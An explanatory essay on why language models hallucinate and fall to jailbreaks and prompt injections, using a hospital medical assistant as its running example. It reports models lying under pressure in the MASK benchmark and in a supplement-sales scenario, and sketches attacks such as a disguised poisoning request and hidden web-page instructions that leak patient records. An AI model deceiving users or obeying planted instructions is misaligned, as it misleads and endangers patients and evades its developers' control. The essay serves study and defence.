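# Hallucination and Adversarial Vulnerability in Large Language Models as Obstacles to Value-Aligned Behaviour

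## Hallucination, adversarial inputs and what a guarantee would require

A large language model (LLM) generates text by repeatedly predicting how the text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, and so now do agents, which search the web, write software and send messages with little supervision. LLMs have two persistent weaknesses. They sometimes produce false statements in the same assured tone as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. They are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model behave in a way its developer tried to prevent.

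Both weaknesses matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Developers train models to be honest and to refuse to help with harm. Hallucinations defeat the aim of honesty, and successful attacks often defeat the aim of refusal. A developer who wants to promise good behaviour therefore has to address how often each will happen and under what conditions.

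Suppose a hospital group puts an LLM on its website to answer patients' medical questions. The developer has trained it to be honest, including about the limits of its information, and to refuse to help anyone hurt themselves or others. It can read documents that patients upload and web pages it finds by searching. This is an ordinary product, and it can fail in all the ways described below.

### How developers build a language model

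Before an LLM processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word may be a single token and a rare drug name four or five. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *The Price of Intelligence* (Russinovich, Salem and colleagues) explains that most applications pick the token at random, weighted by these probabilities, to get more varied text than they would by always taking the most likely token. The same question can therefore get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. In the paper's example, a model reproduces a fact correctly in 99 percent of draws and fails in the other 1 percent, or it succeeds for 99 percent of the plausible phrasings of the question and fails for the rest.

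The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, whenever the prediction is poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, states that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a patient's question, it may continue with three more questions, as a page from a web forum might.

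Alignment training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. In a common variant, another AI model does the judging. Direct preference optimisation also uses pairs of better and worse answers, but trains the model on them directly, without first learning a reward score. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, developers can reward correctness. All of these methods change the weights that pretraining set, and none adds a separate set of rules for the model to consult before it answers. Developers also add filters and monitors around the finished model, which together with refusal training make up its safeguards.

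### False statements

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all correctly formatted but wrong, and none with a warning. Russinovich and colleagues include in their own article a reference that Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated for one of their claims, and note that no paper by the cited author supports the claim.

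Some hallucinations are errors about the world. The medical assistant might recommend insulin for severe hypoglycaemia, an example from Russinovich and colleagues. Insulin would further lower the patient's already dangerously low blood sugar, so following the advice could kill the patient. Or the assistant might cite a nonexistent study in a leading journal showing that grapefruit extract cures pancreatic cancer.

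Other hallucinations are errors about a text in the model's input. For example, a doctor might upload a protocol for bacterial meningitis that calls for a steroid shortly before the antibiotic or together with it, and the assistant's summary might put the steroid an hour after the antibiotic. Anybody could catch this error without medical knowledge by comparing the summary with the protocol. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls errors about the world factuality hallucinations and errors against the input faithfulness hallucinations. Others use "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" for roughly the same split, but the match is inexact because researchers disagree about what an extrinsic error should be measured against.

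*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring hallucination against the training data and not counting factual error alone as hallucination. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. The model answers Tokyo. This is false, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it is consistent with the training data, so under this definition the model has not hallucinated. A true answer can also count as a hallucination. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the document says they were held, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

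There is a good engineering reason to separate hallucination from outdated knowledge, since the two faults need different repairs. Abstention, in which a model declines to answer when it lacks the information, avoids invention but does not update stale knowledge. The distinction matters much less to a patient. An assistant that recommends a drug regulators withdrew last month has misled the patient, whatever its training data contained, and a developer that has promised honest and accurate answers has to count that as a failure. The broader definition of hallucination, plausible falsehood presented as fact, therefore fits better when the question is whether a developer has kept its promise.

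The disagreement over definitions matters in practice because published hallucination rates often measure different things. For example, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) counts only claims that a supplied source does not support. A model could do well on that measure and still invent people's birthdays when no source is supplied. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures.

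Lying is a separate fault from hallucination. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a statement that differs from the model's own belief, with the intent that the receiver take it as true. A model's belief here is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another one. The test uses one prompt that creates pressure to misstate a fact, for example by asking for promotional material that the truth would spoil, and then asks about the fact directly in three neutral prompts. If the answer under pressure contradicts a stable neutral answer, it counts as a lie. If the neutral answer is wrong, the model is inaccurate, whether or not it also lies.

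Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but somewhat less honest (−0.60). So a developer can make a model more knowledgeable without making it more honest. The individual percentages deserve some caution because the automatic scoring agreed with hand labels in 86.4 percent of the cases that Ren and colleagues checked, and because they built the intent to mislead into the scenarios rather than measuring it in the models.

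The medical assistant can also illustrate this. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), which also notes that people confuse lying with hallucination, includes a setting where the model acts as a salesperson who must sell at any cost. Suppose a supplement company licenses the assistant and gives it a similar instruction. The model says that the company's pills have no effect on blood pressure when asked neutrally, but tells a customer that they lower it. More medical knowledge would not help, since the model could already give the correct answer.

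### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The two main uses of adversarial inputs differ in who writes the hostile text and who gets hurt.

In a jailbreak, the user writes the adversarial input, wording a request so that it gets past safeguards that should stop it. The victim is usually a third party but sometimes the user. For example, someone who plans to poison a relative asks the medical assistant for help and is refused, then disguises the request and gets an answer. The answer breaks the developer's rule but gives the user what they wanted.

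In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The user is typically the victim. For example, a patient might ask an assistant to summarise a page about statins whose author has hidden instructions in it. The assistant then recommends that author's supplement, or sends the patient's uploaded records to a stranger. The patient did nothing wrong and may never find out. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the term to 2022. It attributes the fault to the lack of any boundary inside the model between instructions and data, since both reach the model as tokens.

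Jailbreaks and injections require different defences. To resist a jailbreak, the assistant has to refuse the user, whereas to resist an injection it has to keep obeying the user while ignoring a third party's instructions in the same stream of text. An attack can produce a false statement as easily as a harmful one. For example, if planted instructions make the assistant misreport a dose, the patient reads a plausible falsehood caused by an adversary.

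### Stating the norms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The definition is reasonable, but nobody can test an output against it. To make it testable, the developer can write down the norms, and the model's behaviour is then value-aligned to the extent that its outputs follow them. The behaviour is controllable to the extent that the people with authority over the model, and nobody else, can change or stop what it does. By this definition, a prompt injection is a failure of control even when the resulting output is harmless, because someone without authority changed what the model did.

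Developers do write such documents. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how it works. The Model Spec sets out a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, from the businesses that build on its models and from users. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher authority. A few hard rules, mostly prohibitions against serious harm, apply to everyone. The rest are defaults, including truthfulness, which only an explicit instruction can override. A hospital would presumably want honesty to be as fixed as the refusal to help with harm, as it is in the medical assistant's norms.

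The operational definition doesn't address whether the norms are good or whether the model "holds" them in any deeper sense. It also doesn't assume that models already comply. OpenAI calls the document a target and lists four reasons why its models fall short of it. Training can lag behind a revision of the text, can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the text, and can never cover every situation that arises in real use. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

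### Three strengths of assurance

The claim that an assistant follows its norms can be weak or extremely strong. Let $v(x)$ be the probability that the model's output breaks a norm when the input is $x$. This is a probability because the model samples tokens at random.

The weakest claim is good average behaviour, meaning that the mean of $v(x)$ is low over some set of test inputs. Most published evidence is of this kind. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of test scenarios that measures how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. The scenarios are meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of examples. Such a score is useful for comparing models and finding weak spots, but it doesn't measure how often the hospital's patients will meet a failure, because the scenarios are not a sample of those patients' questions.

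A stronger claim bounds the failure probability on a stated distribution of inputs. If $D$ describes how often each input occurs, the claim is that the average of $v(x)$ over $D$ is at most some small number $\varepsilon$. To support this claim, the hospital could have doctors check the answers to a random sample of real questions. If 3,000 sampled questions produce no failure, the hospital can reject a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with about 95 percent confidence, because at that rate the chance of 3,000 clean answers would be $0.999^{3000}$, or roughly 5 percent. This result is still compatible with 100 bad answers a day if the assistant handles 100,000 questions a day.

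A bigger problem is that an attacker doesn't draw questions from $D$. A working jailbreak might never have appeared among last month's questions, so it adds nothing to the average, but its $v(x)$ could be close to 1. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates safety evaluation, which uses plain hazardous prompts, from jailbreak evaluation, which measures whether behaviour gets worse after testers transform the same prompts with adversarial techniques. Jailbreak evaluation is harder to pass, but its result is still an average over the attacks that the testers thought of. Attackers can also try the same attack many times. If an attack works 1 time in 100 and the tries are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 100 tries.

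The strongest claim is a worst-case guarantee: $v(x)$ is at most $\varepsilon$ for every permitted input, including those nobody has thought of. In the strictest version, $\varepsilon$ is zero. Testing alone can't establish this, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ inputs of just 20 tokens. A worst-case guarantee needs an argument from how the system works, which is sometimes available for ordinary software. In an SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can rule this out with parameterised queries, which keep the form's contents separate from the commands. David C writes that the database engine can then never interpret the input as an instruction. He thinks prompt injection may never have a remedy of that kind.

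A worst-case guarantee is easy to get if the system doesn't have to be useful. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which outputs "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. Such a model wouldn't help a poisoner, but it wouldn't help a patient either. It is much harder to avoid false and harmful answers on every input while still answering the questions the assistant exists to answer. Partial guarantees are possible when ordinary software limits what the model can do. If a hospital's assistant can send data only to the patient's own screen, no hidden instruction on a web page can make it email the patient's records to a stranger. That guarantee holds for every input, but it doesn't prevent other harms, such as the assistant wrongly telling the patient to take insulin.

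## How pretraining produces false statements

A model that learns to imitate text will also imitate the mistakes in it. But Kalai and colleagues prove that even a base model trained only on true statements should produce false ones, and that for some kinds of fact anyone with the training data can calculate a minimum rate of false statements.

The proof applies to models that are good but not perfect at the task of pretraining, which is to give every text roughly the probability with which it occurs, including texts missing from the training data. Some other models never err. One is a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, and another is a program that recites a random training document, provided all the documents are true. Each does the pretraining task very badly. A model that did the task perfectly wouldn't err either, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data.

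### From writing statements to checking them

To write only true statements, a model must in some sense be able to tell them from false ones. This is an ordinary classification problem, and researchers have studied for decades why classifiers make mistakes. The proof shows that the causes of those mistakes also lead to false statements in generated text.

The plausible strings in a domain, such as all sentences that assign a birthday to a person, can be divided into a set $V$ of valid strings and a set $E$ of errors. The training distribution $p$ gives probability only to valid strings, so $p(V) = 1$. The base model is another distribution, $\hat{p}$, and its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability it gives to strings in $E$.

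Now imagine a quiz in which half of the items come from $p$ and the other half come uniformly at random from $E$. The task is to label each item valid or erroneous. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. A base model has had no training for the quiz but can take it anyway, because it gives a probability to every string. The rule is to label a string $x$ valid if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and erroneous otherwise. (A model that spread all its output evenly over the false strings would give each of them exactly $1/|E|$.) If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of items that get the wrong label, then

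$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta .$$

The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how often a false string appears in the quiz and in the model's output. A false string that the model wrongly accepts has only a $1/(2|E|)$ chance of being the next quiz item, but the model outputs it with probability above $1/|E|$. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's output error rate as to its error rate on the quiz.

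The argument needs one more step to cover true strings that are wrongly rejected. Suppose 30 percent of real text falls below the threshold, which makes it 15 percent of the quiz. If $\delta$ is zero, 30 percent of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Hardly any of that output can be true, because there are only $|V|$ valid strings and the model gives each string below the threshold a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Valid strings below the threshold therefore make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output, and the rest of the 30 percent must be false.

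In an extreme case, the bound is almost exact. Suppose the strings are birthday claims about 1,000 people whose birthdays appear nowhere in the training data. There are 1,000 true claims and 364,000 false ones, and a model with no information about the birthdays gives each claim the same probability, 1/365,000. This is just under the threshold, so the classifier rejects every claim and gets half of the quiz wrong, and $\delta$ is zero because no claim is above the threshold. The bound is $1 - 1/364$ and the actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.73 percent. Spelling, by contrast, follows a pattern that is easy to learn, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ can be close to zero and the bound allows a model that never misspells a word.

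The proof does not depend on generating text one token at a time, even though a model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with some date. One can rewrite any distribution over whole documents as a series of next-token probabilities, so the two are statistically equivalent. An earlier paper by two of the same authors, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), allows that token-by-token generation may still cause errors in practice, because real models can do only a limited amount of computation.

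### Calibration in base models

The bound is informative only if $\delta$, a measure of miscalibration, is small. This requirement is undemanding, and even a model that gives every string the same probability would meet it. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a forecast of 30 percent, and likewise for every other percentage, whereas $\delta$ depends on only one threshold. An auditor could estimate $\delta$ by sampling training text and model output and comparing how much of each sample exceeds the threshold.

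Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small because it minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over real text. Suppose 70 percent of real text lies above the threshold but only 60 percent of the model's output does. Let $A$ be the set of strings above the threshold. Multiply the model's probability for every string in $A$ by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At $s = 1$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ is $\hat{p}(A) - p(A) = -0.10$, so making $s$ slightly larger than 1 lowers the loss. A similar adjustment lowers the loss whenever $\delta$ isn't zero, so $\delta$ must be zero at a local minimum if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

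The evidence mostly supports this. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showing that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. But a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while an open-ended answer can be worded in several ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris". Accurate probabilities for each wording don't automatically add up to an accurate probability that the answer is Paris.

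Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured how confident models are in the meaning of their answers. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest. If such a model gives the same answer in 70 percent of the draws, that answer is right about 70 percent of the time.

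Their explanation resembles the rescaling argument. A model that is right only 60 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident could lower its loss by giving its favoured answer less probability. To do that, it has to estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up with that answer. It usually can't do this for a maths problem that it works out step by step, and the base models were indeed miscalibrated on such problems. They were underconfident. On school-level word problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, but many samples disagreed with it.

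Base models are not calibrated by every measure, however. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares the randomness of a model's output with its loss on human text. Instruction tuning, a form of alignment training, reduced the gap between the two in every model family except Llama 3, where a software problem may explain the result. This gap is not $\delta$, so the proof does not depend on it.

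### Facts that appear only once

Real training data contain some people's birthdays and lack others. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and that goes back to Alan Turing, can estimate how much is missing. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 12 of them belong to species that appear in the log only once, the estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the log is 12 percent. This is because, if any one bird were removed from the log, its species would be missing from the other 99 only if it were one of those 12.

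Kalai and Vempala applied the estimate to facts, and Kalai and colleagues extended the result to cover prompts and abstention. Their singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer. The singleton rate estimates how often a new example from the same source would contain an answer to a question that is never answered in the training data.

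They then assume that the facts are arbitrary: each question has one correct answer, and nature picks it uniformly at random, independently of all the others. With at least 99 percent probability, any training algorithm then produces a model for which

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta ,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The 2 is there because both the correct answer and "I don't know" count as valid. The proof relies on a neat trick. Training can't depend on birthdays that aren't in the data, so one may as well pretend that nature picks them after training has finished. The model's quiz labels for those birthdays are then wrong half of the time on average, whatever the algorithm did.

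Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.20, each person has 364 possible wrong dates, $\delta$ is zero and there are 100 million training examples. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.0055. The third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.0146. Subtracting both from 0.20 gives a lower bound of about 0.18, so at least about 18 percent of the model's responses give a wrong birthday.

With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.90. The right-hand side is then negative, so any error rate satisfies the inequality. The bound rises above zero at roughly 330,000 examples. Below that size, the statistical margins in the proof are too wide to give a positive bound, but this doesn't mean that small datasets are safer.

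Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate close to the lower bound of 18 percent. It memorises every birthday in the data. For everyone else, it abstains as often as the source of the data does and otherwise picks a date at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1 percent, so the minimum for a calibrated model is between 18 and 20.1 percent.

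Collecting more text may not lower the singleton rate much. Kalai and Vempala note that in many power-law distributions a constant fraction of items occurs exactly once, however large the sample. Developers also remove duplicates from training data. In the medical assistant's training data, the dose of a common painkiller appears thousands of times, but a rare interaction between two drugs might appear in a single case report.

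Published articles, by contrast, each tend to appear in many places, such as indexes and authors' CVs, so invented references are not statistically inevitable. Models have still invented them, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the earlier example. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one reason, since even a very large model has to store many other things in its weights.

### Other causes of error

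A model can also fail where a pattern exists and data are plentiful. Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so its prediction would be the same if the sentence began with "He". For questions with $C$ options and one right answer, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least $2(1 - 1/C)$ times the lowest quiz error that any model of the given type can reach. If half of the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", that lowest quiz error is 1/2. With two options, the error rate is therefore at least 1/2, no matter how much text the model has trained on.

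Kalai and colleagues put letter counting in the same category. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better and sometimes answered 6 or 7. The task is difficult partly because these models receive the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, V3 had the information it needed about spelling but lacked a good way of using it.

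The answers to other questions are too hard to compute. Suppose the training data consist of encrypted messages, each followed by its correct decryption. If the cipher is secure, a model without the key can't tell right decryptions from wrong ones. With a million possible messages, the lower bound on its error rate is about $1 - 0.000002 - \delta$, so a calibrated model is wrong nearly every time. "I don't know" would be a valid response, but those data wouldn't teach the model to give it.

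Errors also arise when a prompt differs from the training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in the training data and so lead some models to answer wrongly. Some prompts have no true continuation. If a patient asks an assistant for the standard dose of a drug that doesn't exist, any number it gives will be false.

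Base models also reproduce falsehoods in their training data. Kalai and colleagues offer no theorem for this because the reason is obvious. They note that alignment training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The singleton argument doesn't explain errors about a text in the input, such as a summary that puts the steroid after the antibiotic when the protocol doesn't. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why these errors must occur. A developer who can check outputs against the source can also filter out those that contradict it.

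### How realistic the assumptions are

The general bound assumes only that the training distribution contains no errors. The singleton bound assumes much more, above all that facts are arbitrary and independent. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption, but much medical knowledge doesn't. For example, a new beta blocker probably shares many side effects with older ones, so a model can guess them reasonably well even if its training data barely mention the drug.

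The earlier theory of Kalai and Vempala treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object that if this were right, no model could make discoveries, because almost everything new it produced would be false. They propose instead that some unseen statements form a "frontier" of reasonable candidates. If the model's statements from the frontier are true with average probability $\gamma$, it makes $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ discoveries for every hallucination there, which is one when $\gamma$ is 0.5 and four when it is 0.8.

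They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They scored the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on more facts seen only once made more correct discoveries. So in a field with real structure, a higher singleton rate can mean more opportunities for good guesses as well as bad ones, and the error rate can be well below the singleton rate.

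The assumption of error-free data is less of a problem, because Kalai and colleagues are looking for a minimum error rate and reasonably expect messier data to raise it. But Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that "fact" has an odd meaning in the earlier theory. A statement counts as a fact if it has some chance of appearing in the source of the training data, so false claims on a forum about miracle cures would count as facts if that forum were the source.

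Kalai and colleagues also assume that there is only one way to write each fact, as when the prompt fixes the date format. They expect more hallucination when there are several ways, but they don't prove it. Calibration over strings may mean little about facts. Kalai and Vempala observe that trigram models have naturally calibrated token probabilities and still produce mostly gibberish. Reassuringly, Nakkiran and colleagues found calibration over meanings too. But they used questions with short, checkable answers, so their results are weaker evidence about a page of medical advice.

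The least realistic assumption may be that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data, and Kalai and colleagues call it unrealistic. The 18 percent in the birthday example is an average over the training distribution, so it may not hold for a hospital's patients. Patients who mostly ask about common drugs would see fewer errors of this kind, and patients with rare diseases would presumably see more.

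### An experimental check

Commercial developers rarely release their training data, so outsiders can't count the facts that appear in it only once. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built small models for which they knew every fact in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, the film, its director, its genre and the year. They controlled the share of facts that appeared once by changing how often records repeated. As that share rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent.

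A rise of only half a point per point is compatible with the theory, because miscalibration also rose and the bound subtracts it. But Miao and Kearns didn't check the inequality strictly, and they report that the exact coefficients varied considerably between models and datasets. Their experiment is much stronger evidence for the direction of the relationship than for any particular coefficient.

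The researchers also made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating a few training examples. This makes a model overconfident about those examples, so it produces them more often and uncertain combinations less often. In some bigram models, giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the examples halved the hallucination rate. The researchers then trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current LLMs, on 10,000 invented biographies. In one transformer, T5-Small, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40 percent. However, accuracy on direct questions stopped improving, whereas it kept rising slowly with ordinary training.

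The 40 percent figure shouldn't be generalised, because T5 has a separate component for reading the input, which most current chatbots lack. In GPT-2, whose design is closer to theirs, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8 to 10 percent. A miscalibrated model can therefore hallucinate either less or more than a calibrated one. The published version lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, presumably Kalai and Vempala, so the check wasn't fully independent of the theory's authors.

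### Why only calibrated base models must err

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to a common claim. They describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it doesn't match the distribution of its training text. In the birthday example, the bound implies that a model with no errors must have a $\delta$ of at least 0.18. Such a model abstains where real text would contain an answer.

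Pretraining discourages a model from sacrificing calibration to avoid errors, since the cross-entropy loss penalises miscalibration. Kalai and Vempala also note that a model is unlikely to break off mid-sentence and admit ignorance when its training data contain no such retractions. Alignment training has other objectives, so it can trade some calibration for fewer errors, although the way benchmarks score abstention often discourages this.

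Giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. They keep the assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They prove that, under those assumptions, a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. If at most 1 in 365 unseen statements is true, any unseen statement that the model favours has at least a 364 in 365 chance of being false. Distributing the probability differently doesn't help, because the model has no basis for preferring one unseen statement to another.

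The database system avoids false statements by never producing anything new. A medical assistant with that restriction couldn't apply what it has learned to a patient whose case differs from the textbook. The alternative is to give the model some basis for telling true unseen statements from false ones. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on outputs might provide this basis, and reasoning can also provide it for structured facts. Neither helps with a birthday or a lone case report that the model never learned. The assistant has to look up such facts or abstain, and to know when to do so, it needs some internal signal of whether it has learned the answer.

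## How a model comes to answer when it does not know

Such a signal exists, at least in the models whose internals researchers have examined. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as basketball. Researchers can measure how active a feature is, and they can steer the model by strengthening or weakening the feature while the model runs. If this changes the output, the feature probably helps to cause it.

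### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. In the middle layers they found some features active almost only on known names and others active almost only on unknown ones. One of the unknown-name features responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men".

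To test whether these features affect abstention, they steered the chat version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model abstain almost every time. Altering the weights so that the model could no longer represent that feature made abstention much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced abstention only slightly. They had found these features in the base model, so alignment training seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

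The features also affect recall. Models have components called attention heads, some of which carry facts about a name to the place where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was known.

### A default tendency to decline

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a fuller circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. They prompted it with "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, so that it acted like a base model, and it continued with "pickleball". When they asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

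The chat formatting activates "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default, a result that Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls counter-intuitive. Unfamiliar names make the model more likely to decline. When the model is asked what sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name activates "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

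This mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined to answer. Several known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. The medical assistant could fail in the same way if a patient asked how a common painkiller interacts with an obscure supplement.

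The interventions mostly fit this account. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced answers like "Underspecified", and weakening them enough in the Karpathy question made the model abstain. But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model abstain about Jordan, and the changes generally had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

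Abstention can depend on the role a model is playing, not only on what it has learned. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, reports that role-playing as a child made an "I don't know" feature in Claude Haiku more active, even though the model could normally answer the question.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a more worrying example in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Kazei asked it 784 questions. The 147 it abstained on were all about things from after its training data ended. It answered all 296 questions about things from before then, and got 156 wrong. Nearly all the questions about the later period named a year, so the model may have abstained because of the year rather than because it lacked the answer.

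Researchers have found features for familiar names in models from Google, Meta and Anthropic, so current models probably have similar ones. It is much less clear how strongly those features control abstention in current models. Ferrando and colleagues found weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 2B, and the Anthropic model studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is now two years old.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model never learned

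Alignment training can also cause errors about facts that a model learned in pretraining. The example answers in supervised fine-tuning, written by people or other models, often contain facts that are new to the model. Several researchers had suspected that training on such answers teaches a model to make claims it has no basis for.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. To find out which facts the model had learned, they collected 170 of its answers to each question, using ten different sets of worked examples. If none of the answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. Otherwise, they put it into one of three grades of known. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

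The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when the score on a separate set of questions peaked, because the model had learned few of them by then, but they did a lot of harm if training continued for 50 passes through the data. After fine-tuning on unknown facts alone, the model got 95.6 percent of the best-known test facts right with early stopping and 55.8 percent after all 50 passes.

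Across all the mixtures, a simple formula fitted the test accuracy well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u ,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model had learned so far, each as a fraction of the training set. If half of the set is unknown and the model learns everything, the unknown half costs about 4 points, slightly more than the known half adds.

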